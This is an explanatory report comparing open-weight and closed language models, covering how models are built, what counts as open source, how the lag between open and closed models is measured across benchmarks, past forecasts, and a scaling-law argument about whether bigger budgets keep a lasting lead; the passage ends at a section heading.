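# Can open-weight AI reach the frontier, or will it specialise in mid-sized models?

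## What open models are, and what is being predicted about them

A language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, consists of a very large file of numbers, called weights, and a much smaller program that does arithmetic with them. The companies with the strongest models mostly keep the weights on their own machines and sell access. These models are closed, meaning that outsiders can use them only through the owner's products or programming interface. Other developers publish their models' weights online, and anyone with enough hardware can download, run and alter these open-weight models.

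Closed models have mostly led since ChatGPT came out in November 2022, with open-weight models trying to catch up. Some observers expect open-weight models to reach the frontier, meaning the highest general capability of any model at a given date. Others think the frontier takes more computing power and know-how than open developers can get, and expect them to do better with mid-sized models, of roughly 7 to 70 billion parameters, built for narrow tasks such as code and summarisation.

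### How a model is made and run

The numbers in the file are the model's parameters. Nearly all of them are weights, multipliers that set how strongly one value inside the network affects the next, and people use "parameters" and "weights" almost interchangeably. The program takes in text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words in numerical form. It then multiplies and adds these numbers through many layers of weights and outputs a probability for every possible next token.

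The weights start out random. In pre-training, the network repeatedly predicts the next token in an enormous body of text, and after each batch an algorithm slightly adjusts the weights towards values that would have predicted better. Moonshot AI, a Chinese start-up, pre-trained its Kimi K2 model on 15.5 trillion tokens, according to the model's technical report (Bai et al., 2025). A model at this stage can continue a text but makes a poor assistant. Post-training turns it into a useful assistant through fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of examples) and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training strengthens whatever led to success. The weights then stay fixed during inference, the everyday use of the model.

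Pre-training takes far more computing power than fine-tuning. Allison Huang's *Open-source Language Models* (2023), a study based on cases and interviews, gives an example of each. BigScience, a volunteer research project, pre-trained its BLOOM model on 384 of Nvidia's A100 processors for three and a half months. LMSYS, a university-based group, made its Vicuna model by fine-tuning one that Meta had already pre-trained. That took eight A100s one day, or about 5,000 times fewer processor-days. Vicuna was also a much smaller model, so the comparison exaggerates the saving, but it explains why published weights matter so much to people without a data centre, who can fine-tune a model that someone else has already pre-trained.

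Post-training can also be expensive now. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, from October 2026, describes Kimi K3.1 Pro as a version of Kimi K3 with substantially more computing power used for post-training, including reinforcement learning across hundreds of domains. On the company's own test of long coding tasks, the score rose from 55.95% to 61.2%.

Models also differ in how many of their parameters they use at once. A dense model uses every parameter to process every token, so doubling the parameters roughly doubles the arithmetic. A mixture-of-experts model splits its large layers into many parallel blocks, called experts, and a small router sends each token through only a few of them. The model can therefore gain parameters without a proportional increase in arithmetic. Kimi K3 has 896 experts and uses 16 per token, plus two that all tokens share, according to the dashboard of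 the research firm SemiAnalysis. The model card for Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* lists 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 104 billion, just under 4%, are active for each token.

Using only some of the experts for each token saves arithmetic but not memory, because the model may use any of them for the next token and the machine has to hold them all. At four bits per weight, K3 takes up about 1.4 terabytes, while a dense model of 70 billion parameters takes up 35 gigabytes and fits on a single large processor. Active parameters are therefore a poor guide to whether a model counts as mid-sized. Kimi K2 has only 32 billion active parameters, well inside the 7-to-70-billion range, but it has a trillion in total and is too large to run on an office workstation.

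### Open weights and open source

Journalists and developers often call any downloadable model "open source". The Open Source Initiative (OSI), the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, defines open-source AI more strictly. Anyone must be free to use the system for any purpose, and to study, modify and share it. So that people can exercise those freedoms, the developer must provide the parameters, the complete code for training and running the system, and a description of the training data detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

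Hardly any well-known model meets the Open Source Initiative's (OSI) definition of open source AI. According to the OSI's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions*, volunteers tested the definition and found that Pythia, OLMo, Amber, CrystalCoder and T5, mostly built by research groups, qualified. Meta's Llama 2, Microsoft's Phi-2, Mistral's Mixtral and xAI's Grok failed. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reviewed sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the data recipe the OSI requires. It does cite a Swiss public consortium that trained a national model on public supercomputers and released the weights, data and training code together.

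*Open and Closed* (2026), by the analyst firm RedMonk, calls a model "fully open" if it carries an OSI-approved licence, so a developer can keep the training data and code secret and still qualify. The OSI warns in *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* (2026) that such a licence does not mean a model meets the OSI's definition of open-source AI.

Some critics think the OSI is too lenient. The security researcher Bruce Schneier argues in *AI Industry is Trying to Subvert the Definition of "Open Source AI"* that training data is a neural network's source code, so a definition that lets developers withhold any of it makes no sense. The OSI replies that the law often forbids sharing data such as medical records, and that requiring developers to share all their training data would confine open-source AI to a tiny niche. The dispute has little bearing on the race with closed models, because the leading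 downloadable models don't meet even the OSI's definition.

Someone who has only a model's weights can run and fine-tune it, but cannot rebuild it or see how its developer made it. To get a better base model, they have to wait until somebody with the means trains and publishes one. Any forecast about open-weight models is therefore largely a forecast about whether a fairly small number of organisations will keep paying for pre-training and giving away the results.

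### Who the open developers are

Huang says these organisations need three things: inputs, know-how and incentives. The inputs are computing power, data and algorithmic insights, and they determine what sort of project a developer can take on. Turning them into a working model takes know-how, which means skilled people, good documentation and software tools. Incentives determine whether the developer publishes the result.

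In 2023, Huang used these factors to sort developers into three groups. Large technology companies and for-profit laboratories had the inputs and know-how to pre-train large models, but most had little reason to publish them. Non-profit and volunteer laboratories had strong reasons to publish, but they depended on donated computing and kept losing engineers to better-paid jobs in industry. Academics and individuals could only fine-tune models that others had pre-trained.

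That last group had declined quickly. In 2019, two master's students with no experience of language modelling replicated GPT-2, then OpenAI's best model, using about $50,000 of computing that Google sponsored. By 2022, building BLOOM took a French government grant worth around $5 million and more than 1,200 researchers, one of whom told Huang that nobody felt ownership of the project.

Huang concluded that open models would steadily improve but keep trailing closed ones. The developers most eager to publish their models had the fewest resources, and they relied on a few wealthy developers that also published theirs, above all Meta.

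The factors have held up better than the groups. Well-funded companies that publish their best work, to win users or for other commercial reasons, are no longer rare. In RedMonk's survey of May 2026, all 17 Chinese models had downloadable weights, while 64% of the 42 American models were closed. The French company Mistral released the weights of a trillion-parameter model in October 2026 (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*). Governments also sponsor open models on a larger scale than before. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a mixture of experts with 688 billion parameters, built under a South Korean state programme for "sovereign" AI. Open developers are therefore no longer just hobbyists and underfunded professors, though none of this shows that the better-funded ones can match the budgets of OpenAI or Google.

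### From a leaked model to trillions of parameters

In February 2023 Meta offered LLaMA, a family of models with 7 to 65 billion parameters, to researchers who applied for access. Somebody leaked the weights within about a week, and people soon released many cheap fine-tuned versions.

The burst alarmed Luke Sernau, a senior engineer at Google. Fortune (2023) identified him as the writer of an internal memo from early April 2023. Patel and Ahmad (2023) published the memo in *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*, but said they disagreed with it. Sernau argued that Google had "no secret sauce", and that outsiders were doing things with $100 and 13 billion parameters that Google struggled to do with $10 million and 540 billion. He expected rapid tinkering with small models to soon make up for their size, because a fine-tuning update cost about $100 and others could add their own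 updates to it.

Some of the evidence was weak. The claim that Vicuna had matched Google's chatbot relied on GPT-4 as the judge, a method Sernau also called suspect. Huang cites later work by Gudibande and colleagues arguing that such imitations copy a large model's style but not its reasoning.

Open-weight models closed much of the gap with the best closed models, though they did so by getting bigger. SemiAnalysis scored models on a composite of four benchmarks, with the best result of each era set to 100. Llama 2, with 70 billion parameters, scored 39.9, while OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 75.7. In December 2024, V3 from the Chinese company DeepSeek scored 94.1, close to GPT-4o's 95.5. DeepSeek then released R1, which was trained to reason at length before answering. At its debut, R1 beat every other model RedMonk charted on a test of hard science questions. The benchmark analysis *How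 far behind are open models?* found that the gap was smallest around then, in January 2025.

Kimi K2, released in July 2025, had more than a trillion parameters. Kimi K3 followed in July 2026 with 43 times as many parameters as the largest LLaMA. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported that the weights of K3.1 Pro came out in early November.

### What the two forecasts claim

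"Open-weight models will reach the frontier" can mean at least four things, and some of them can be true while others are false.

- Leading outright: the most capable model in the world, at some date, is one that anyone can download.
- Matching at release: on the day it comes out, an open-weight model is as capable as the best closed model.
- Matching after a steady delay: whatever level closed models reach, an open-weight model reaches it a roughly constant number of months later.
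- Matching on some tasks: open-weight models equal the best closed ones at certain kinds of work and trail at others.

Sernau made the boldest claim, that open alternatives would eventually eclipse OpenAI unless the company changed its stance. Jamie Dborin's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* based its date on measurements of the gap between open and closed models. According to Mozilla, closed models still held the top four places on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, the measure Dborin plotted, on 1 September 2026, three months before that date. An open model that caught up would match only the best closed models released so far, since closed developers finish their models some time before they release them.

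Huang's conclusion is closest to a steady delay, as is the phrase "perpetual catch-up", which the researcher Nathan Lambert uses in the newsletter Interconnects. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the average delay at four months for early 2026. A company that needs a certain level of quality to process invoices only has to wait a few months for it, but a company that uses open models while its rivals use the best model available is always behind them. If progress speeds up, the same four months amount to a larger difference in capability. Huang also says that the danger of misuse depends on what a model can do in absolute terms, so a model well short of the frontier may still be dangerous.

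Open models have already matched the frontier on some tasks. According to Mozilla, Kimi K3 debuted in first place on a leaderboard where developers vote blind on website code. On expert-graded professional work, it trailed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 by 92 Elo points, which means losing about 63 of every 100 head-to-head comparisons. Either result quoted alone can give a misleading picture of how close K3 is to the frontier.

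The forecast that open models will specialise is similarly ambiguous. Developers might specialise by choice, because small models are cheaper to run and quicker to improve, which was Sernau's reasoning, or by necessity, because they cannot afford anything larger. Mid-sized models might also do well alongside large open-weight ones, with each doing different work. In Interconnects' *What comes next with open models*, Lambert leans towards a division of labour, but between small open models and closed ones. The small models, ten times faster and a hundred times cheaper, would serve as tools for closed agents (models that carry out multi-step jobs on their own). RedMonk's finding that small models compete well in specialised disciplines but lag in general ability is consistent with all three versions of the forecast.

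Only specialisation by necessity, in which developers build mid-sized models because they cannot afford larger ones, contradicts the forecast that open-weight models will reach the frontier. Kimi K3 and Mistral Large 4 are evidence against it in 2026, because their developers could plainly afford to build models with more than 70 billion parameters. It could still come true later. In Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), Lambert expected Chinese open-weight laboratories to run into funding trouble, perhaps before the end of the year. He expected this to affect their models' capabilities three to nine months later, which would be during 2027.

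## How far open models trail closed ones, and how that is measured

There are two ways to measure how far open-weight models trail closed ones. The gap is the difference in score between the best closed model and the best open-weight model on the same day. The lag is the time between a closed model first reaching a score and an open-weight model matching it. When closed models have barely improved for a while, the gap can be tiny even if the lag is long. A big jump by closed models can create a very large gap while the lag is still short.

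The lag can be calculated from release dates and test scores alone. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses the Progress Index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, which puts models from different years on one scale. Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 337 on it. The first publicly available closed model to score at least that much was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, released on 1 September 2026. Moonshot AI published K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November, so the lag at release was 64 days.

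By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days, because another 29 days had passed without the release of a better open-weight model. The lag grows by one day each day and drops only when a better model comes out, so a figure from a release day is always a low point. If no open-weight model beats Kimi K3.1 Pro until early March 2027, the lag will have reached six months by then.

On 3 December, the best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368, which was 31 points ahead of the best open model. This gap changes only when someone releases a better model.

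Raschka's other release-day lags show no obvious trend. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind in July 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in January 2025, and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in July 2026. R1 was nearly twice as far behind as Llama 3.1, despite its reputation as the model that caught up. Amazon's Ergo, the strongest American open-weight model, was 175 days behind when it came out on 1 December 2026.

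### What the main measurements found

Epoch AI measures how far open models trail closed ones on its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one score per model. In October 2025, it estimated that open models had trailed by an average of 3.5 months (90% confidence interval 1.1 to 5.3) and 7 ECI points since January 2023. Both figures varied a lot over the period. For a few weeks in the summer of 2024, Llama 3.1 405B was statistically level with the best closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, until OpenAI released o1-mini.

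Epoch AI calculated the four-month average for early 2026 in a second study, in May 2026. It also found an average gap of 8 ECI points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, Epoch took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent closed leader that was not clearly better. Because ECI scores are estimates, it resampled the benchmark results many times and refitted the index each time. It counted an open-weight model as having caught up with a closed one if the open-weight model scored higher in at least 5% of the resamples.

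That rule is lenient, because an open-weight model can lose 19 out of 20 comparisons with a closed model and still count as matching it. When Epoch instead required the best estimate of the open-weight model's score to be higher, the average lag rose from four months to six. Anyone citing either figure should probably state which rule it uses.

The two studies averaged in different ways, and four months is well inside the first study's interval, so the move from three months to four is not good evidence that open models are falling further behind. Epoch thinks its figure may be too low, partly because open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks.

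A study of 17 benchmarks on the forum LessWrong, the same one that found open models closest in January 2025, examined how much worse open models do. Nine of the benchmarks were public, and the other eight were held-out tests, whose tasks are kept private so that developers can't train on them, although a few had partly leaked. For each benchmark, the study set a series of score thresholds, usually 5 percentage points apart, and measured the time between the first closed model crossing each threshold and the first open-weight model doing so. OpenAI's o1-preview crossed several thresholds on 12 September 2024 and DeepSeek-R1 crossed the same ones on 20 January 2025, so the study counted a lag of 4.3 months for each.

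The study estimated from about 110 such crossings that open-weight models trailed closed models by 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks and by 8 to 10 months on held-out ones.

The study can measure a lag only after an open model has matched a closed model's score, so it leaves out every score that only closed models have reached. It can show the age of the closed model that today's best open-weight model equals, but not how long open developers will take to equal today's best closed model. Raschka and Epoch can't show that either.

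In computer security, the lag between open and closed models is roughly the time defenders have to prepare before anyone can download the abilities of today's best closed models without the safeguards. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, estimated this lag at 4 to 7 months in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, based on two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks that each needed a particular skill, GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 from February. On simulated company networks, where a model has to carry out a whole attack, it got only as far as Opus 4.5 from November 2025. The lag had shrunk from the 6 to 10 months AISI measured for open-weight models from January to September 2025.

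Other estimates for security are similar. In October 2026 Epoch AI placed the newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on a cyber version of its index. Lyptus Research, which tested models on 291 offensive security tasks, put the gap at 5.7 months, according to The Decoder. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest open-weight model on cyber at its release, but still significantly weaker than the best closed American models. It didn't estimate the gap in months.

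As in security, open models trail closed ones by more in visual and spatial reasoning than the general indices suggest. Epoch found a lag of about seven months on a test that uses photographs of IKEA furniture assembly.

### Amazon's tests

When Amazon (2026) launched Ergo on 1 December 2026, it compared the model with seven other open-weight models and five closed ones on nine public tests and three held-out ones. Amazon was promoting its own product and ran most of the tests itself. The table below shows ten of the twelve tests, with an asterisk on results from independent leaderboards. Among the closed models, GPT-5.5 is from the previous generation, while Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra are from the current one.

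| Test | Tasks | Kimi K3.1 Pro (open) | Ergo (open) | Opus 5.5 (closed) | GPT-6 Astra (closed) | GPT-5.5 (closed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE | public | 77.9 | 74.2 | 71.3 | 71.2 | 69.2 |
| GDPval-AA | public | 89.0 | 86.2 | 90.8 | 87.5 | 83.3 |
| AutomationBench-AA | public | 73.3* | 70.0* | 69.5* | 68.5* | 47.3* |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | public | 63.3 | 46.2 | 65.2* | 58.3 | 13.1 |
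| Terminal-Bench Science | public | 35.7 | 21.3 | 61.2 | 67.9 | 6.3 |
| FrontierSWE v2 | public | 29.3 | 31.5 | 62.3* | 65.5* | 9.3 |
| ProgramBench | public | 24.1 | 23.5 | 68.8 | 54.8 | 10.1 |
| AI SWE | held-out | 58.6 | 65.4 | 85.3 | 80.8 | 55.3 |
| Code Quality | held-out | 28.1 | 32.1 | 49.6 | 45.2 | 22.4 |
| Ultra Long Horizon | held-out | 13.1 | 20.5 | 60.1 | 44.9 | 7.3 |

K3.1 Pro scores 77.9 on DeepSWE, a public coding test, ahead of Fable 5.2 at 75.2 and Opus 5.5 at 71.3. But it loses to Opus 5.5 by 58.6 to 85.3 on AI SWE, a set of software tasks from Amazon's own businesses, and by 13.1 to 60.1 on the very long tasks of Ultra Long Horizon.

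Amazon's role as tester matters most for Ergo, because Ergo is its own model. Ergo beats every other open-weight model on all three of Amazon's held-out tests, but on only one of the nine public ones. Amazon argues that the held-out tests are the most objective measure because it keeps their data out of training. But a company that trains and tests a model for its own kind of work should expect a good result even if no task leaked. This is less of a worry when comparing Kimi with Opus 5.5, because Amazon made neither.

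### Why the tests disagree

DeepSWE probably no longer distinguishes the best models. Between GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's score rose by only 2 points on DeepSWE but by more than 25 on Amazon's AI SWE. Either OpenAI got much better at Amazon's software tasks and hardly any better at DeepSWE's, or DeepSWE is saturated, meaning that strong models already solve nearly all the tasks in it that they ever will. GDPval-AA, a test of professional work, looks even more saturated. A small open-weight model called Inkling 2 Small scored 88.4 on it, above both GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.2, though it was far behind both on AI SWE. A lead on a saturated test is weak evidence that a model is at the frontier.

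Saturation can't explain the results on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of work at a computer's command line, because GPT-5.5 scored only 13.1 on it. The open-weight K3.1 Pro beat GPT-5.5 by 50 points, more than GPT-6 Astra's 45. On AI SWE, however, K3.1 Pro beat GPT-5.5 by only 3 points, while Astra beat it by 25. Training aimed at public benchmarks would be expected to produce this pattern, even without cheating. SemiAnalysis points out that a developer can raise a public score by building many practice tasks that closely resemble the ones in the test.

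Closed developers can also target public benchmarks, and the study of 17 benchmarks suggests only that they do so less. Publishing a test also doesn't guarantee that open models will do well on it. Anyone can see what ProgramBench involves, yet K3.1 Pro scores 24.1 on it and Opus 5.5 scores 68.8. On an independent leaderboard, the open-weight GLM-5.3 scores 30.2 on FrontierSWE v2, less than half of Opus 5.5's score.

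Open-weight models seem to trail closed ones by more on longer tasks. In AISI's results, the lag is four months on short tasks and nearly seven on its main simulated network, where the full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI treats the second figure as weaker evidence because it has only a few such networks. It also can't tell whether a model that stalls halfway lacks the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to keep following a long plan.

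Ultra Long Horizon is weaker evidence of a long lag than it first appears, because K3.1 Pro scored 13.1 on it, ahead of two older closed models, GPT-5.5 (7.3) and Anthropic's Opus 4.8 (5.7). K3.1 Pro beats GPT-5.5 on all twelve of Amazon's tests. GPT-5.5 came out on 23 April 2026, 195 days before K3.1 Pro's weights, so on these tests the best Chinese open-weight model was probably less than about six and a half months behind the public frontier at release. The exact lag is unknown because Amazon's table leaves out the closed models released in between.

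A 47-point gap with Opus 5.5 is therefore compatible with a fairly ordinary time lag. Closed models were bad at very long tasks in the spring of 2026 and fairly good at them by the end of the year, and open-weight models haven't made that jump yet. They may do so in a few months, as they have with earlier jumps. But for a company that needs a model to work unsupervised on a large job in December 2026, this huge gap matters more than the lag.

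The test set-up can also distort the comparison, often against open models. Testers who want to keep their tasks private tend to avoid Chinese developers' own services and run the models through other hosts, some of which introduce small faults. AISI also used other hosts and made no special effort to get the best out of the open-weight models, so it thinks it slightly underestimated them. The token budget can matter even more. According to The Decoder, Lyptus Research found that GPT-5.3 Codex could handle tasks that take a human 3.1 hours with a budget of two million tokens, and tasks that take 10.5 hours with ten million.

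Some held-out tests have favoured closed models in another way. OpenAI had access to part of FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, and the organisers of ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, had to send semi-private tasks through closed developers' interfaces to test their models. Either could have let closed models reach a given score earlier than they otherwise would have, which would lengthen the measured lag. The 8 to 10 month lag on held-out tests may therefore be somewhat too high, but it would take many such errors to bring it down to Raschka's 64 days.

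Even a good composite score can miss differences that users notice. Kimi K3 scored higher than Claude Fable 5 on a set of benchmarks that SemiAnalysis chose, but the firm's staff kept using Fable for their daily work. They attributed this partly to Anthropic's better software around the model and partly to the limits of benchmarks.

### Models that the public cannot use

Nearly all of these lags are measured against the public frontier, which excludes models that closed developers have finished but not released. According to SemiAnalysis, OpenAI finished training GPT-4 218 days before releasing it. Anthropic showed Claude Mythos to selected users in April 2026 and released Fable, the public version, in June. If training ended in mid-February, as SemiAnalysis assumes, the public release came 114 days later.

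Counting waits of that length makes the gap much longer. Ergo reached Fable 5's level 175 days after Fable 5 came out, but 289 days, or more than nine months, after mid-February. The second figure is rough, because the February date is a guess and Anthropic may have improved the model before June. Open developers also hold finished models back, as Moonshot AI did with K3.1 Pro, though perhaps not for as long.

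Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, estimates a longer gap than the public indices show. In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he wrote that American frontier companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Unlike the people who compile the indices, he knows what Anthropic has in-house, but his company sells closed models.

Amodei wrote in his essay that Anthropic had delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. Lotz reported the delay in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026), and StanislavKrym quotes the passage in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026). Amodei also wrote that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved.

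A pause in closed releases can shorten the measured lag without open developers working any faster. Suppose a closed developer has a model ready on 1 March but holds it back until 12 April, and an open-weight model reaches the same score on 1 July. The measured lag is 80 days, but it would have been 122 without the pause. If the open-weight model had come out in early April, it would have counted as the leader, even though an unreleased closed model was at least as good.

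A pause in training, by contrast, does slow the closed developer's progress, but the effect takes longer to appear. Anthropic's six-week pause can't affect any index until the delayed model would have come out, which will be in 2027. Either kind of pause affects the lag only if no rival releases an equally good model in the meantime, since the lag depends on the best closed model from any company. Neither kind improves open-weight models that are already out, such as K3.1 Pro, which continue to age.

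### How past forecasts turned out

In July 2024, Mark Zuckerberg published an open letter alongside Llama 3.1, predicting that future Llama models would become the most advanced in the industry, starting the following year. This was plausible, because Llama 3.1 405B was then about level with the best closed model. But Llama 4 Maverick, released in April 2025, fell short. It scores 133.5 in Epoch's October 2025 data, below both OpenAI's closed o1 from December 2024 (140.6) and an open-weight update of DeepSeek-V3 from March 2025 (136.2).

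Meta launched Muse Spark as a closed model in April 2026. By August, Fortune (2026) was writing that the company had struggled to keep up with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The open-weight version, Muse Spark Open, scored 28.1 on Amazon's AI SWE test, less than half K3.1 Pro's score.

The most precise forecast was that open models would catch up with closed ones on 3 December 2026. The lag on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index had been shrinking since the summer of 2024, and Dborin, a founder of the start-up Doubleword, drew a straight line through it and extended the line to zero. Raschka published on the forecast date, using a related Artificial Analysis index, and found a lag of 93 days. Ergo, which Amazon had released two days earlier as a "frontier open-weights model", was almost six months behind.

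Dborin also doubted the forecast. The same post repeats the analysis on 18 separate benchmarks, where the average lag is almost flat at just under five months, and that flat trend predicted later results fairly well. Coding accounted for much of the improvement in the headline index. The lag on the coding index had fallen from 15 months to one or two, while on most of the other benchmarks it had grown moderately.

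SemiAnalysis also saw open-weight models catching up faster. It divides the history of language models into three eras and measures how long open-weight models took to match the closed model that began each one. They took 8.5 months to match o1-preview, which began the reasoning era, and 4.8 months to match Opus 4.5, which began the era of agents. SemiAnalysis concluded that the time halves with each era, but three eras are few to base a trend on, and the result depends on which starting models are chosen. Open-weight models took 6 months to match GPT-5.2, which scored higher than Opus 4.5 on the same tests. Closed models also keep improving while open ones catch up. Kimi K2.6 passed Opus 4.5 in April 2026, but three days after its release OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which scored more than 6 points higher than Kimi K2.6 on the ECI.

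In March 2026 Nathan Lambert wrote in Interconnects that open models had always been 6 to 18 months behind closed ones, and that the gap was "more likely to grow than shrink". Closed developers were moving into long and specialised tasks, in fields such as law and health care, where little of the necessary data is on the public web. Distillation (training a model on another model's outputs) was also getting harder.

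The gap hasn't widened so far on the general indices. Raschka's release-day lag fell from 95 days for Kimi K3 to 64 for K3.1 Pro, and by the middle of the year Lambert was surprised that the closed models' margin had not grown, given how much more computing power they had. On very long tasks, however, the gap did grow, as he had expected. The previous closed generation scored about 7 at best on Ultra Long Horizon, so no open-weight model could have been more than about 7 points behind it. By December the best closed model, Fable 5.2, scored 72.6 and the best open-weight one, Ergo, scored 20.5. Some of that growth is an artefact, because a test that is too hard for every model can't show a gap, but the difference is now very large.

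In an Interconnects essay in May, Lambert made two narrower predictions. One was that open models might need 12 months or more to make coding agents dependable enough for everyday work, as Opus 4.5 had in December 2025. He meant usefulness in practice, not benchmark scores, since Kimi K2.6 had already passed Opus 4.5 on SemiAnalysis's tests when he wrote. In August, SemiAnalysis called GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 "genuinely capable" of many of the tasks that had earned Anthropic its fortune, which suggests that open models reached that point about eight months after Opus 4.5.

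The other prediction was that nobody would release an open-weight equal of Claude Mythos in 2026. Lambert had spoken to most of the Chinese laboratories, and wrote in Interconnects that they were "heavily resource limited" and had no immediate way to scale up their training as the big American ones had. He was too pessimistic about general ability, since K3.1 Pro scores above Fable 5, the version of Mythos released to the public in June, on the Progress Index. But Lambert had singled out software engineering and cybersecurity as the fields where Mythos was a landmark, and in cybersecurity the prediction still held in early December. In October, Epoch estimated that the best open-weight model on its cyber index was six to seven months behind. AISI had warned in July that the lag it measured did not indicate whether open-weight models would repeat Mythos's jump. Lambert published an Interconnects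 post titled "Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?" on 30 October, after a series of serious software vulnerabilities had come to light.

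## Whether developers who spend more must stay ahead

Most developers of open-weight models have less money than OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, and their models have stayed some months behind. Several researchers have worked out when spending the most guarantees a lasting lead, which depends a good deal on what people want the models to do.

### What cheaper training does for rich and poor developers

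Training a model to a given standard gets cheaper every year, because new processors do more arithmetic per dollar and new algorithms need less of it. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) give the example of training a program to classify images with 93% accuracy, which cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* describes two effects of the falling cost of training a model to a given level of performance. The access effect is that poorer developers can now afford to train models with abilities that used to be out of their reach. The performance effect is that developers can train a better model on the same budget, so the richest can train models better than any that existed before.

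Suppose training becomes ten times as efficient. A developer with $1 million can make a model that used to cost $10 million. A developer with $100 million can make one that would have cost $1 billion, which perhaps nobody had tried. The poorer developer has gained a lot, but the richer one still has 100 times as much to spend.

Pilz and colleagues therefore expect each new ability to appear first among the biggest spenders, then at companies with moderate budgets, and last among individuals, by which time the biggest spenders will have newer abilities. Smaller companies may face pressure to specialise in fields where the leaders compete less. In 2023, some models already beat GPT-4 in finance, coding assistance or role-play, though they trailed it in general.

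The value of a lead in performance depends on the task. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, so spending heavily on a better one today would bring little benefit. When a task has a ceiling like this, the leaders stop improving and everyone else catches up. In trading or litigation, where the aim is to beat an opponent, a slightly better model can earn its user most of the winnings. A company may also keep its customers after losing its technical lead, for instance because it has built its model into office software they already use.

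The basic version of this theory assumes that people can use only the models they train themselves. That assumption is false for people who use published weights, but the theory still applies to developers such as Moonshot AI that pre-train open-weight models.

### The argument that small budgets catch up

*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) argues that extra spending eventually improves models very little. "Meek" models are those made or run on a limited budget. The argument has four premises.

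1. A model's loss falls with effective compute, but with diminishing returns. Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token. Effective compute is the amount of arithmetic spent on training, multiplied by the gains from better algorithms and data.
2. Hardware and algorithms improve at steady rates, and every developer benefits equally. They assume that hardware gets 1.4 times better each year and algorithms 2.8 times.
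3. One developer spends the same amount every year, while the frontier developer multiplies its spending by about 3.6 each year.
4. A difference in loss corresponds to a difference in useful ability.

The first premise comes from scaling laws, which are curves that researchers have fitted to the results of many training runs:

L(C) = A·C^(−α) + L₀

Here C is effective compute, A is a constant, and L₀ is the loss that no model can eliminate, because text is never perfectly predictable. The rest is reducible loss, and the exponent α sets how quickly it falls as C grows.

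Let s be the yearly growth in efficiency that everyone shares, and g the yearly growth in the frontier developer's spending. If both developers start with effective compute C₀, the difference in their losses after t years is

ΔL(t) = A·(s^t·C₀)^(−α) − A·((s·g)^t·C₀)^(−α)

The difference starts at zero and grows at first because the frontier developer's loss falls faster. But both terms shrink towards zero, so the difference must eventually shrink too.

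The table below shows this calculation for α = 0.154, s = 4.2 and g = 3. These values are illustrative but close to published estimates. Losses are given as shares of the reducible loss that both developers start with.

| Year | Loss, fixed budget | Loss, growing budget | Difference | Ratio | Natural log of ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.0 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.46 | 0.18 | 1.4 | 0.34 |
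| 4 | 0.41 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 2.0 | 0.68 |
| 6 | 0.27 | 0.10 | 0.17 | 2.8 | 1.02 |
| 10 | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.09 | 5.4 | 1.69 |
| 20 | 0.012 | 0.0004 | 0.012 | 29 | 3.38 |

The difference peaks near 0.21 after about 3.4 years and falls to 0.09 by the tenth year. By then the frontier developer is spending 59,049 times as much as its rival.

The date of the peak depends heavily on the exponent. The exponent of 0.154 comes from a 2022 study by Hoffmann and colleagues. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) reports only 0.093, from much smaller experiments with different data and a different way of splitting text into tokens. With 0.093, the peak is just as high but comes after five and a half years, and the difference in the tenth year is still 0.17.

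Evidence from real models is mixed on this argument. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson compared the best models overall with the best ones that cost between $0.50 and $1 per million tokens, and found that their scores on a general knowledge test had become much closer. When they compared models by number of parameters instead, the gap seemed to stay constant or even grow, though they call the data inconclusive. The price comparison uses the cost of running models, which falls very quickly, so it is weaker evidence about who can afford to train them.

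### Accuracy and task length

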